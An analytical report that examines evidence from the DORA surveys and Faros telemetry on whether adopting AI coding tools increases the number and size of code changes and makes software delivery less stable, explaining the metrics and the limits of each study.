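# Does AI coding adoption raise change volume and lower delivery stability? The evidence and its limits

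## How code changes reach production and how stability is measured

AI coding tools write or edit software at a developer's request. Some complete a line while the developer types, while others, called agents, take on a whole task and submit the result for approval. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of respondents said they used AI at work. Does adopting these tools lead teams to release more changes to users, and does it make delivery less stable? Several sources, including two consecutive DORA surveys, have found an association between heavier AI use and less stable delivery, but its cause and size are uncertain.

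DORA is a research programme on software delivery that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. Its name originally stood for DevOps Research and Assessment. DevOps is the practice of treating software development and operations as one job. Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from DORA's annual survey. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no survey in 2026, so the 2025 survey is the most recent.

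### From a developer's machine to production

A change is a modification to code or configuration that its author intends for production, the live system that people use. Configuration is included because a wrong setting can take down a service just as a wrong line of code can, and DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) counts both.

For example, an online shop might want each discount code to work only once per customer. A developer, or an AI tool under the developer's direction, writes the software change on a feature branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect anyone else's work. The team makes releases from the main branch, which is the shared version. Version control software tracks both branches, and each set of changes the developer saves in it is called a commit.

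When the code looks ready, the developer opens a pull request (PR), which proposes adding the change to the main branch. A colleague reviews it, sometimes asks for revisions, and then approves it. Review time depends partly on batch size, the amount a team changes at once, which at this stage is usually measured in lines per change.

Continuous integration (CI) is the automated building and testing of each change. It commonly starts as soon as the PR opens, so that the reviewer can see the test results next to the code. It often runs again after the merge, because two changes that pass separately can still fail together. If a test shows, for instance, that the shop accepts a single-use discount code twice, the change goes back to its author before the fault reaches customers.

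After the merge, many teams test the software in staging, an environment built to resemble production. Staging never matches production exactly, and some faults appear only under real traffic and data.

Deployment puts the new version into production. Some teams deploy each change by itself, while others let merged changes collect for a day or a week and deploy them together. Batch size can therefore also be measured as the number of changes per deployment. In 2024, DORA proposed that growing batch size explains why AI adoption is associated with instability, but did not show that it does.

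Suppose the shop deploys the change and the checkout page starts refusing every discount code, including new ones. This fault is an escaped defect, which is a defect that passed review and testing and reached production. The team can roll back, which restores the previous version, or write a hotfix, a small urgent change that repairs the fault. A rollback is usually quicker, but if nine other changes went out in the same deployment, it may remove those too.

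Some escaped defects take longer to show. If the new code miscalculates the discount by a cent on certain orders, nobody may notice for two weeks, and by then a rollback makes little sense. The team instead makes an unplanned deployment to fix the calculation.

The steps after code is written all have limited capacity. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates such a pipeline, in which changes queue for review, pass through CI and are deployed on a schedule. In this model, writing code faster raises change volume, the number of changes entering the process in a given time, which gives reviewers more work. Whether users get changes sooner then depends on how much spare capacity the later steps have.

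### DORA's five metrics

DORA groups its five software delivery metrics into two factors, throughput and stability. The definitions below follow Harvey's *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, the programme's own guide. The last column draws on Alenezi's proposed measurement protocol for field studies.

| Metric | Factor | Definition | Where a team finds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Throughput | Time from commit to running in production | Version control, PR records, deployment log |
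| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Number of deployments in a period, or the time between them | Deployment log |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair | Incident records |
| Change fail rate | Stability | Share of deployments that need immediate repair, such as a rollback or hotfix | Links between incidents and deployments |
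| Rework rate | Stability | Share of deployments that the team did not plan and made to fix a problem in production | Deployment log and incident links |

The 2025 survey scores the second factor as instability, so a higher score is worse. Lead time is measured from the commit, so it does not change if an AI tool cuts the work before the commit from two days to a morning.

DORA stated explicitly in 2024 that a fault caught before production is not a change failure, and it treats a change stopped on its way to production as a success for the process. Delivery stability therefore depends on both the code and the checks on it. Code from an AI tool could contain twice as many defects as before without raising the change fail rate, provided that review and testing caught all the extra ones. The rate could also rise with no decline in code quality if reviewers had less time for each change. A rise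 in instability does not by itself show whether the code or the checks got worse.

Some metrics with similar names count failures that occur before deployment. *MetricSynth* (2025), a framework for collecting engineering metrics from several platforms, lists a "main fail rate" under alignment with DORA. This is the percentage of builds that fail on the main branch. DORA would treat many of these pre-deployment failures as the process working as intended.

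DORA added rework rate to its metrics in 2024 because of a problem with change fail rate. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) recounts that in DORA's first study, in 2014, change fail rate did not correlate well enough with the other metrics to form a single measure with them. The researchers had long suspected that it was a stand-in for the amount of repair work a team has to do. In 2024 they tested this by asking about unplanned deployments to fix bugs users could see. The answers were related to change fail rate, and DORA considers the two together a reliable factor. Rework rate also captures errors that cause no immediate failure, such as a discount that is a cent out. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends watching it as an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development, but this is a consultancy's advice and doesn't show that AI raises the rate.

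DORA originally counted recovery time, then called "mean time to recover", as a stability metric. In 2023 DORA narrowed it to failures caused by a change, which excludes events such as a data centre outage, and now counts it under throughput. GitLab's *DORA Metrics* still lists four metrics and puts the time to restore service under instability. A claim that AI makes delivery "less stable" may therefore be based on slower recovery in one source and on more frequent failure in another.

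A single score for throughput and stability would hide a case in which throughput rises while stability falls, the combination that Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, describes for AI. DORA has argued for years that speed and stability are not a trade-off, and the best teams in its data do tend to do well on both, but the correlation is loose. More than half of the teams in the 2024 survey showed differences between their throughput and their stability. When DORA sorted the answers into four groups, the change fail rate was 5% in the fastest group, 20% in the second-fastest, 10% in the third and 40% in the slowest.

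Failed deployments were common in 2025. The median answer for change fail rate was between 8% and 16%, and about 38% of respondents reported a rate above that range. The median rework rate fell in the same range, with about 47% above it. These figures are a poor benchmark for a particular team, since a phone app and a mainframe system fail in different ways and on different schedules. Harvey recommends applying the metrics to one application at a time and warns against combining them across teams or whole organisations, which large studies of AI adoption can hardly avoid doing to some extent.

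### Failure rates and failure counts

Both of DORA's stability metrics are rates, with deployments in the denominator. Suppose a team makes 100 deployments in one quarter and 5 fail, then makes 200 the next quarter and 10 fail. Its change fail rate is 5% in both quarters, but in the second, users face twice as many failures and the engineers on call to respond to them are interrupted twice as often.

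Change fail rate, the share of deployments that fail, is the better guide to how risky a single deployment is, while the number of failures is closer to what users and on-call staff experience. If AI raises change volume and deployments rise with it, the two measures can diverge quickly. A team that doubles its deployments has to halve its change fail rate to keep the number of failures the same. Some studies report change fail rate and others report incidents per week or per PR, and a finding of one kind neither confirms nor refutes a finding of the other.

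The number of deployments, which is the denominator of the change fail rate, can also change for reasons that have little to do with quality. Alenezi simulates two teams, one with weak testing, review and deployment practices and one with strong ones, and gives both AI agents that repair builds and help with deployment and incidents. In one version of the experiment, neither team writes more changes than before. The weak team's change fail rate drops from 23.5% to 16.7%, but its failures per week only fall from 0.85 to 0.81. Most of the improvement in the rate comes from splitting the same work into more deployments, 4.8 a week instead of 3.6. The strong team's failures rise from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, but its rate falls from 1.8% to 1.7%, which on its own would suggest that stability had improved slightly.

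Repairs can inflate the denominator too. In Alenezi's model, when the weak team uses AI-generated code without the agents, its deployments rise from 3.6 to 4.5 a week, but its planned deployments stay at 2.5. Every additional deployment is rework, yet it still counts towards deployment frequency, a throughput metric where higher is supposed to be better. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real teams, but the arithmetic would be the same for any team. Alenezi recommends that studies report planned deployments and failures per week alongside the usual ratios. Few sources on AI adoption report all of these.

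Failure rates and simple failure counts don't measure how severe each failure was. A deployment that makes an online store reject discount codes for ten minutes and one that disables checkout for a day each count as one failed deployment.

### Survey answers and telemetry

In surveys, people report on their work from memory and by their own judgement. Telemetry is data that version control, CI, task and incident systems record automatically. Surveys can cover companies that use entirely different tools, as well as things that no system logs, while telemetry gives exact times and counts for whatever the systems record.

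DORA's figures on AI come from its surveys. In 2025 it asked respondents roughly what percentage of changes or releases degraded service and then needed repair, and what percentage of deployments in the past six months were unplanned fixes for bugs that users could see. Few people will know either number exactly. DORA says precision is not always necessary, because teams generally know whether things are getting better or worse. This is partly right, since people tend to remember a rollback. They are less reliable about their own speed. In a trial that Alenezi cites, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. The trial is a good reason to treat respondents' estimates of AI's benefits with care, but it does not discredit what they say about failed deployments, because misjudging one's pace is a different error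 from forgetting an outage. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, gave a similar warning about its own 2026 survey. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* quotes the company as saying that the findings reflect perceptions, not system telemetry, and that the correlations do not prove cause.

Telemetry also has limits, because it covers only the activity a system records. CircleCI (2026), a company that runs CI for other firms, analysed nearly 28 million workflow runs from more than 22,000 organisations over four weeks in September 2025. No survey comes near that scale, but a workflow run is an automated build or test job, and the change behind it may never reach production. CircleCI calls the number of daily runs "throughput", which differs from DORA's factor of the same name.

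Failures require even more interpretation, because someone must decide which deployment caused each incident. Alenezi proposes linking a failure to a deployment if it occurs within seven days, then repeating the calculation with three and fourteen days to see whether the result holds. A longer window catches more faults that take time to appear, but it also links more failures to deployments that didn't cause them. Two careful analysts could therefore calculate different change fail rates from the same logs.

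Each study also defines AI adoption in its own way, as a score or usage level for reliance on AI tools. DORA built its 2024 score from seven survey questions about how much respondents relied on AI, both in general and for tasks such as writing code, summarising information and writing tests. It preferred reliance to frequency of use because people may do important work only rarely. Alenezi would instead measure the share of merged changes that logs or labels attribute to AI. A developer who has AI explain unfamiliar code all day and then types the fix by hand would score high on the first measure and near zero on the second.

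## What the DORA surveys of 2024 and 2025 found

DORA first examined AI closely in 2024. The researchers compared people's reliance on AI with eighteen outcomes, from job satisfaction to company performance, and most were better where reliance was higher. Software delivery was the main exception. Heavier AI use was associated with slightly lower throughput and, by a wider margin, lower stability. In 2025, heavier use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

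### The 2024 sample and its questions

Nearly 3,000 people answered DORA's survey in early 2024. The figure of 39,000 respondents often cited with its AI findings is the total for a decade of surveys, and most of those people responded before AI coding tools were common.

DORA found respondents through blog posts, emails, social media and word of mouth, and used a recruited panel to fill gaps in certain industries and under-represented groups. Developers made up 29% of the sample, managers 23% and senior executives 9%. The researchers found no major differences between the make-up of their sample and that of a 2023 survey of over 90,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. This is some evidence that the sample resembles the industry, but it can't show whether AI enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to reply.

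DORA had more questions than one person could reasonably answer, so it randomly assigned each respondent to one of three overlapping sets of questions, on AI, the workplace or platform engineering (building shared in-house tools for developing and deploying software). It did not randomly assign AI use, so heavier and lighter users of AI may differ in other ways that affect stability.

The split also means that the AI estimates may be based on far fewer than 3,000 people. DORA does not print the sample size beside them, but in the same chapter it reports a correlation of 0.56 between team performance and product performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.60. By the usual formula, 3,000 answers would give a narrower interval, about 0.53 to 0.58, and the published interval fits a sample of about 900. If the AI estimates come from a sample of similar size, they are less precise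 than the headline sample suggests.

DORA used factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together, to choose the seven reliance questions in its adoption score. Of the twelve tasks it asked about, six grouped with general reliance on AI: writing code, explaining code, optimising code, summarising information, documentation and writing tests. The score excludes debugging and code review, although 48.9% of respondents who review code relied on AI at least in part to do so. It therefore mostly measures reliance on AI for producing and understanding code, and writing tests is the only checking task it includes.

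Another limitation is that the adoption score covers one person's habits, while delivery stability is a property of an application that a whole team may work on. A manager who uses AI to summarise documents all day could get a fairly high score even if the team's developers barely use it. DORA concedes that connecting an individual's AI use to the performance of a team or organisation is "difficult and noisy". If the noise is random, it is more likely to hide a real association than to create a false one, but it may not be random.

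### The 2024 estimates

DORA expressed each result as the estimated change in an outcome when AI adoption rises by 25%. The rise is in the adoption score, so it does not mean 25% more users or 25% more AI-written code. These are the estimates that bear most directly on the path from writing a change to running it:

| Outcome in 2024 | What respondents described | Estimated change per 25% rise in AI adoption |
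|---|---|---|
| Documentation quality | Whether internal documents are reliable, current and easy to find | +7.5% |
| Code quality | Satisfaction with the code of their main application | +3.4% |
| Code review speed | Average time to complete a review | +3.1% |
| Productivity | How effective and efficient they feel at work | +2.1% |
| Approval speed | Time from proposing a change to approval for production | +1.3% |
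| Code complexity | How far the intricacy of the code hinders their work | −1.8% |
| Delivery throughput | Lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time | −1.5% |
| Delivery stability | Change fail rate and rework rate | −7.2% |

The last figure is a 7.2% fall in a factor score, a single number that combines the answers on change fail rate and rework rate, so it does not mean 7.2% more outages. Suppose that 10% of a team's deployments fail. We cannot tell from the estimate whether heavier AI use would go with a rate of 10.7%, 17.2% or something else, because a percentage change in the combined score does not translate directly into a change in either of its parts. In principle, most of the fall could come from more unplanned repair deployments, while the share of failed deployments hardly moved.

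DORA described AI's effect on throughput as small but likely negative, and its effect on stability as larger. The heading for both findings was blunter, stating that AI was hurting delivery performance. The researchers defend such causal language by arguing that readers want to know what will happen if they adopt a practice. A survey taken at one moment can only partly answer that question.

In the same survey, delivery was also less stable among respondents who used an internal developer platform, another recent practice. They reported 8% lower throughput and 14% lower stability. The sizes of these figures can't be compared with those for AI, because the platform figures compare having a platform with not having one, while the AI figures are for a 25% rise in a score. As with AI, platform users felt more productive and their teams performed better, despite the less stable delivery. DORA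 called both results surprising.

### Better process measures, worse delivery

In DORA's earlier surveys, better documentation, better code, faster reviews and approvals, and simpler code were all associated with better software delivery. The 2024 estimates for AI were favourable on each of these measures, so delivery should have improved too. Instead, the estimates linked AI to worse delivery, which the researchers wrote was contrary to their expectations.

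The way respondents judged the process may explain part of the puzzle. The code quality estimate records how satisfied they were with their code, and nobody inspected the code itself. DORA suggested that AI may lower people's standards, because a confusing function may no longer seem so bad if a tool can explain it in seconds. It also allowed that reviews might be faster because reviewers trust AI-generated code, or AI's help in reviewing, a little too much, though it did not think this the obvious conclusion. If so, faster reviews would not be an improvement, because the same trust that speeds up approval could also let more faults through.

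DORA's explanation was batch size. AI lets people write much more code in the same time, and the researchers suggested that the field may have forgotten the importance of keeping changes small. They wrote cautiously that "it is possible, even likely, that changelists are growing in size". (A changelist is a set of changes reviewed together.) The rest of the explanation relies on earlier DORA findings that larger changes are slower and more prone to cause instability.

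DORA did not include batch size among the eighteen outcomes it compared with AI adoption in 2024. Its survey analysis therefore does not show whether heavier users of AI made larger changes, or how much of the fall in stability larger changes could explain. To test whether batch size explains the fall, researchers would have to show that changes grow as adoption rises, then compare heavier and lighter users of AI whose changes are about the same size. Any difference in stability that remained would suggest another cause, such as hastier review or code that fails in unfamiliar ways.

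The batch-size hypothesis fits the 2024 results, since larger changes would lower both throughput and stability even if each line of code were as good as before. Other explanations can fit the same results, however. DORA acknowledged a similar limit in the same chapter, when it considered why heavier AI users felt more productive but spent less of their time on work they considered valuable. It suggested that AI might finish the valuable work sooner and leave them with spare time, but admitted that innumerable hypotheses could fit the data.

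In its 2024 report, DORA concluded that a better development process does not automatically improve delivery without the basics, and it named small batches and robust testing among them. People who repeat the batch-size explanation often leave out testing, but the report gives little reason to think small changes are enough if a team barely tests them.

### The 2025 survey

Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey between 13 June and 21 July, and DORA supplemented it with more than 100 hours of qualitative data. In 2024, 75.9% of respondents had relied on AI at least partly for one or more daily tasks. The figure usually cited for 2025 is the 90% who used it at work, although the executive summary also states that 95% relied on it, which is hard to reconcile with the lower number. Both figures leave few non-users, so the 2025 results mainly compare heavier users with lighter ones and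 provide little evidence about what would happen if a team gave up AI altogether.

The adoption score also changed. In 2025 DORA combined reliance on AI with trust in it and reflexive use, meaning how readily a person turns to AI when a problem or task comes up. Two developers who have AI write the same amount of code could score the same on the 2024 questions, even if one trusts the output and merges it after a glance while the other reads every line. On the 2025 questions, the one who trusts it would score higher. The newer score may better measure how far AI has changed someone's way of working, but it mixes use of a tool with opinion of it, and people may trust AI more because their releases have gone well.

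About 30% of respondents in 2025 had little or no trust in AI-generated code, compared with 39.2% in 2024. DORA regards this scepticism as healthy because developers who doubt the code are likely to check it.

In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with higher delivery throughput and higher instability. Only the throughput result had changed direction since 2024, when adoption was associated with lower throughput and lower stability.

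DORA no longer gave percentages but reported standardised effects, which measure change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement." The unit of adoption probably changed too. On its corrections page for the report, DORA titles the detailed chart as the effect of the "AI adoption score scaled", which suggests that each estimate is for a one-standard-deviation rise in adoption.

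DORA plotted ten outcomes, including throughput and instability, on an axis marked from −0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, which gives an idea of how large the effects can be. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.10 would move a team with median instability to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.20 to about the 58th. These shifts are modest, so many teams with heavy AI use must have delivered more stably than many teams with light use. A modest average effect could still matter to a company with hundreds of applications.

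The chart shows an 89% credible interval around each estimate, which is the range that contains the true effect with 89% probability if the statistical model is right. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the limited sample, but not for the possibility that the model left out some other difference between heavy and light users, or that respondents misjudged how often their deployments fail.

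### Why the two years are hard to compare

The published figures don't show whether the instability problem grew or shrank between the surveys, because the two effects can't be converted to a common scale. The 7.2% in 2024 was a percentage change in stability for a 25% rise in a score based on reliance. The 2025 effect is in standard deviations of instability, for a rise in a score that also includes trust and habit. DORA also recruits its respondents afresh for each survey and does not follow the same teams, so a difference between years can reflect who answered as well as what changed.

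The direction of an effect is safer to compare than its size, but even the reversal on throughput needs care, because the 2024 estimate was only slightly below zero. The change from a small negative effect to a small positive one could come from better tools or from practice in using them, and the new adoption score might also have contributed. DORA's preferred explanation is that teams have adjusted for speed, while the systems around them have not yet evolved to manage AI-assisted development safely. This fits the results, but it is an interpretation, because the surveys did not observe any team adjusting.

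Gene Kim, who helped start the research in 2013 and co-wrote a book on programming with AI, gives a similar account in the foreword to the 2025 report. He had called the previous year's findings "the DORA 2024 anomaly". He compares the situation to that of someone who has only ever walked at four miles an hour and is handed a car that does fifty. He says the person will crash without practice, and that the remedy is faster feedback and better control. The 2025 results resolve only half of his anomaly, because throughput improved but stability did not.

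The reversal in throughput also complicates the batch-size hypothesis. In 2024 DORA used it to explain why throughput and stability were both lower, because large changes are slow as well as risky. If changes kept growing in 2025, throughput should have suffered again, but it did not. AI may have sped up enough of the surrounding work to outweigh the delay, or batches may have stopped growing and instability may now have a different main cause.

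### AI as an amplifier

The main conclusion of the 2025 report was that AI is an amplifier. According to Harvey and DeBellis (2025) in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, strong teams use AI to become even better, while in struggling teams it magnifies existing problems. If so, the effect on instability varies considerably around the average. Instability might not increase at all in a team that has quick tests and can deploy its software in small independent pieces, but it might increase a lot in a team that lacks these.

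The case studies in Kim's foreword better support the claim that AI helps strong teams than the claim that it harms weak ones. At Adidas, teams with loosely coupled software (parts that a team can change and release without waiting for others) and fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tied to a central business system saw little or no benefit. At Booking.com, developers who had learned to give AI tools clearer instructions and more context submitted up to 30% more merge requests (another name for pull requests). These gains are all in output or speed, measured by things such as commits and pull requests, rather than in change fail rate or rework. If AI strictly amplified weaknesses as well as strengths, the weaker teams at Adidas would have got worse rather than gained little.

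DORA also found that seven capabilities, including a clear policy on AI and a good internal platform, strengthen AI's positive effect on organisational performance. This does not show that the same capabilities prevent failed deployments, since a company can perform better in the market while its releases remain unstable.

The report replaced the four performance levels of earlier years with seven team profiles, which combine delivery measures with factors such as burnout and friction at work. They include "harmonious high-achievers" and teams stuck in a "legacy bottleneck", where old systems hold them back. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm that follows software developers, says the profiles give a more complete picture but calls them "squishy". Companies will find them harder to measure, and the groups in the data change from year to year. The switch to profiles is another break in the series,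 which makes it harder to track the effect of AI over time.

### Whether faster repair makes instability harmless

One reply to these findings is that AI does raise instability, but that this doesn't matter much. If a team can ship a fix within minutes, users may hardly notice the fault, and the gain in throughput might be worth a few more failed deployments. This seems reasonable, since recovery time is one of the three components of throughput, and throughput improved in 2025.

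DORA tested the idea with its 2025 data. Instability has long gone with worse results elsewhere, such as weaker product performance and more burnout. If AI lets teams absorb failures, those links should be weaker among heavier users of AI. In statistical terms the claim is about an interaction, and for product performance one can write it like this:

product performance = b₀ + b₁ × instability + b₂ × AI adoption + b₃ × (instability × AI adoption)

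Here b₁ is negative, because unstable delivery is associated with worse products. If the reply is right, b₃ is positive, and each additional unit of instability does less damage as AI adoption rises. DORA found no evidence of this. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of how much people used AI.

This result does not prove that no offset exists. Interactions usually need much larger samples to detect than simple effects do, so the survey could have missed a small offset even with 5,000 respondents. Respondents also judged product performance themselves, and someone who has just spent a night repairing a release may judge it harshly. Still, the burden of proof is on those who argue that an offset exists, and the only direct test in the DORA surveys went against them. The burnout result is also easy to understand, because a ten-minute fix may spare the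 users but still interrupts an engineer, as an hour-long fix does.

### DORA's work since the 2025 survey

DORA did not announce that it would skip the 2026 survey until around the start of September that year. On 7 December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling respondents what they could do while they waited for it. According to Circei, the team wants to do more qualitative and observational research and move faster than a yearly cycle allows, and it presented the decision as a step in the programme's evolution. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, describes it more starkly as Google deciding to stop running the annual survey. It is unclear whether the survey will return.

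The gap matters because the tools have changed since mid-2025. Riggins, a technology journalist, told Coelho that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. The survey's findings therefore mostly describe people who used AI to complete code or answer questions and still put each change together themselves. A team that now hands whole tasks to agents may produce many more changes with less human attention to each one, or it may also use agents to test and repair those changes. The survey provides little evidence about which of these effects is larger.

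In May 2026 DORA published its main report of the year, on the return on investment from AI-assisted development. In the report's model, when an organisation adopts AI, productivity first dips and then climbs above its old level in a J-shaped curve. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a podcast episode, puts the dip at one to three months. The Japanese technology outlet @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) gives DORA's reasons for the dip. Teams need time away from ordinary work to learn new methods. Developers spend longer reviewing, because there is more generated code and it may contain invented details or break the company's design rules. Testing and change approval become bottlenecks because they were set up for a smaller flow of work.

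DORA advises companies to budget for this period and not to mistake it for a failed strategy. The learning curve is a plausible account of the first months, but it does not explain the survey results on stability very well. Heavier AI use was associated with less stable delivery in early 2024 and again in mid-2025, much more than three months later. New adopters could have kept arriving in the meantime, and each new generation of tools might restart the curve, but then the dip would be less temporary than it sounds. A manager who follows DORA's advice may also mistake a lasting rise in failed deployments for the learning curve and wait for it to pass.

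Harvey (2026) returned to the 2025 findings in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at the software conference QCon London, and urged engineering leaders to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review, partly to reduce instability. Harvey presented no new survey but, like the return-on-investment report, placed the problem in the steps after the code is written. Removing a bottleneck there can improve both throughput and stability only if something else catches the faults that it used to catch. A team that just approves changes faster would shorten its lead time but could expect more of its defects to reach production.

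## How far AI adoption raises the number and size of changes

DORA's 2024 analysis did not establish whether changes have grown with AI use. Several companies and researchers have since published telemetry on the number and size of PRs, and nearly all found more PRs where developers use more AI. They disagree about how much larger each PR gets and whether teams finish more work.

### More PRs, larger PRs and more finished work

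Each of these can rise without the others, though people often cite a rise in any one as proof that AI has raised output. Suppose the online shop's team builds its discount codes in one PR of 300 lines. If the team splits the same code into three PRs of 100 lines, the number of PRs triples, but customers still get one feature. If an AI tool adds 200 lines of tests and comments to the original PR, the PR grows by two thirds without adding a feature. Finished work can also rise alone. A team that merges 40 PRs a month, 15 of them repairs to earlier mistakes, will finish more features the next month if it merges 40 again and only five are repairs.

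Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering work, turned on an AI code reviewer for 18 of its own engineers. They went on to ship more than twice as many PRs without writing more code. Jellyfish attributes the increase to the engineers shipping their code differently. If the amount of code really stayed the same, the average PR must have shrunk by about half.

Repairs add to the PR count, as they do to the number of deployments. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies the problems that remain after a coding agent's PR merges and who fixes them. If each fix needs its own PR, a flawed change adds at least two PRs instead of one.

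A PR can even reach production without giving users anything new. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an engineer at the company Imprint describes merging 170 PRs in seven days in November 2026, 153 of them from the company's internal cloud system for AI coding. About 150 of the 170 were deployments to production, and the rest were internal tools and similar work. The engineer adds that the deployed code was not necessarily released, since a team can keep a feature switched off.

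The PR count can also leave out changes. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), some projects have turned PRs off, and Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool that lets developers review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents. If a team moved all its work there, its PR count would fall to zero even though it had more changes to handle.

### How Faros compared its teams

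Two reports from Faros, which sells software for tracking and controlling AI-assisted development, include figures on all three quantities. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (July 2025) covers more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams, and *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams.

Faros used the same method both times. It collected up to two years of telemetry from version control, task trackers, CI and other systems, and grouped it by quarter. For each team, it calculated the percentage change in each metric from the two quarters with the lowest AI adoption to the two with the highest. Adoption means use of coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Faros also calculated a rank correlation, which shows whether a metric tends to rise as AI use rises, even if not in a straight line. It reported a metric only if at least six companies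 supplied data for it and the correlation was statistically significant.

On its website, Faros says the 2026 comparison is between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest adoption, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* repeats this. According to the report's methodology, however, the comparison is between teams. The difference matters because the 2025 gains appeared only at team level. Across whole companies, Faros found no significant correlation between AI adoption and overall throughput.

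The design tends to produce large numbers. It compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use, which is the widest contrast the data allow. AI use has grown nearly everywhere, so the low quarters are mostly the early ones, and the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the team in between. Faros reported only significant correlations, so readers see few of the metrics that stayed flat. It also does not explain how it combined thousands of team percentages into one figure. It excluded outliers, but if it then took a plain average, teams that started from very little could still pull the result up, because even a small absolute increase, such as a developer going from one merged PR a month to four, is a rise of 300%.

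### What Faros found in 2025

Developers on teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more PRs, and the average PR was 154% larger. Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* adds that AI adoption did not correlate with how quickly a task or PR went from start to finish. It concludes that developers had more work in progress at once, for instance by working on one feature while an AI tool drafted another, and were not doing each piece of work faster.

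A simple gain in productivity does not easily explain these figures. Twice as many PRs, each two and a half times as large, would mean about five times as many changed lines per developer (1.98 × 2.54 ≈ 5.0), but the same developers completed only about a fifth more tasks. The tasks may have grown, or much of the extra code may have done little to complete them. PR count and PR size may also have risen most on different teams, in which case multiplying the averages overstates the total.

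### What Faros found in 2026

The later report has more measures of volume and size:

| Measure in the 2026 report | Change from low to high AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Merged PRs per developer | +16.2% |
| Average PR size (lines added or removed) | +51.3% |
| Average files edited per PR | +59.7% |
| Tasks completed per developer, of all types | +33.7% |
| Epics (large features) completed per developer | +66.2% |
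| Tasks completed per team that have a PR attached | +210% |
| Deployments per week, from about 10% of the dataset | about −11% |

Here the number of completed tasks rose faster than the number of PRs, the reverse of 2025. This could be because PRs are larger and each one now completes more of a task. The task count also includes documentation, research and design, which may not need a PR.

The 210% rise in coding tasks completed per team is hard to reconcile with a rise of only 16% in PRs merged per developer. Teams may have grown, or one PR may now close several small tasks. Developers may also have started linking PRs to tasks they used to leave unlinked, which would raise the figure without any additional work. Faros interprets the gap between the 210% and 33.7% figures as a sign that AI's effect is most concentrated in writing code, but a change in record-keeping could produce the same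 gap.

The definition of PR size also matters, because it counts deleted lines as well as added ones. Faros also found that the ratio of deleted to added lines rose by 861%, to 9.6 times its earlier level. If the average PR once added 100 lines and deleted 5, that change and a 51% increase in size would mean it now added about 107 lines and deleted about 52, so nearly all of the growth would be deletion. Reviewing those deletions is very different from reviewing 50 extra lines of new code, though a reviewer still has to check that nothing depended on the deleted lines. Faros acknowledges that the deletions could be rework of poor AI code or overdue removal of old systems.

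The 861% increase can hardly describe a typical team. Developers on an established product might delete 30 lines for every 100 they add. At 9.6 times that ratio, they would delete 288 lines for every 100 they added and would soon have no code left. The figure probably comes largely from teams that used to delete almost nothing.

If a team merges 16% more PRs and deploys 11% less often, each deployment carries about 30% more PRs. This would fit DORA's batch-size hypothesis, but the two figures come from different sets of teams, since few of Faros's customers record deployments. Even if batches did grow, that wouldn't show that they made delivery less stable.

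### Why the two reports do not form a trend

Faros's 2026 report warns against reading the difference between its two studies as a decline in AI's effect. The increase in merged PRs was 98% in the first study and 16% in the second, while the increase in PR size was 154% in the first and 51% in the second. The report describes the studies as independent cross-sections that differ in size, period and composition. Each study follows its own teams over time, but Faros did not follow one fixed group of teams from the first study to the second.

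The percentages also have different starting points, because each is relative to the low-adoption quarters in its own dataset. The 2025 data could go back to mid-2023, and the 2026 data to about spring 2024, when AI use was already widespread. A team that goes from 10 merged PRs a week to 20 has a 100% rise, while a team that goes from 20 to 23 has only a 15% rise but ends up merging more PRs. The later report could therefore show a smaller percentage rise even if teams were merging more PRs than before.

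Faros does not always follow its own warning. The 2026 report attributes the lower figure for merged PRs to a bottleneck in code review, which assumes there was a slowdown. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* likewise describes the 67.4% increase in PRs a developer handles each day as "up from 47%" in the earlier dataset. Review may well be holding back merges, and the 2026 report has data on longer review times, but the fall from 98% to 16.2% is not evidence of a bottleneck.

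### PR counts in other data

Individual companies also report more PRs. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) counted the PRs opened by people, not bots, on the main product at Mergify, which makes software for merging PRs. The number per engineer per working day rose from 1.3 in 2023 to 1.7 in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026. Danjou credits better AI models for the latest jump, which is plausible given the timing, but the data come from one team at one company. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) cites data from Linear, a maker of project-tracking software, showing that teams that use agents ship five times as many PRs as two years earlier. Those teams may have been growing quickly anyway, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

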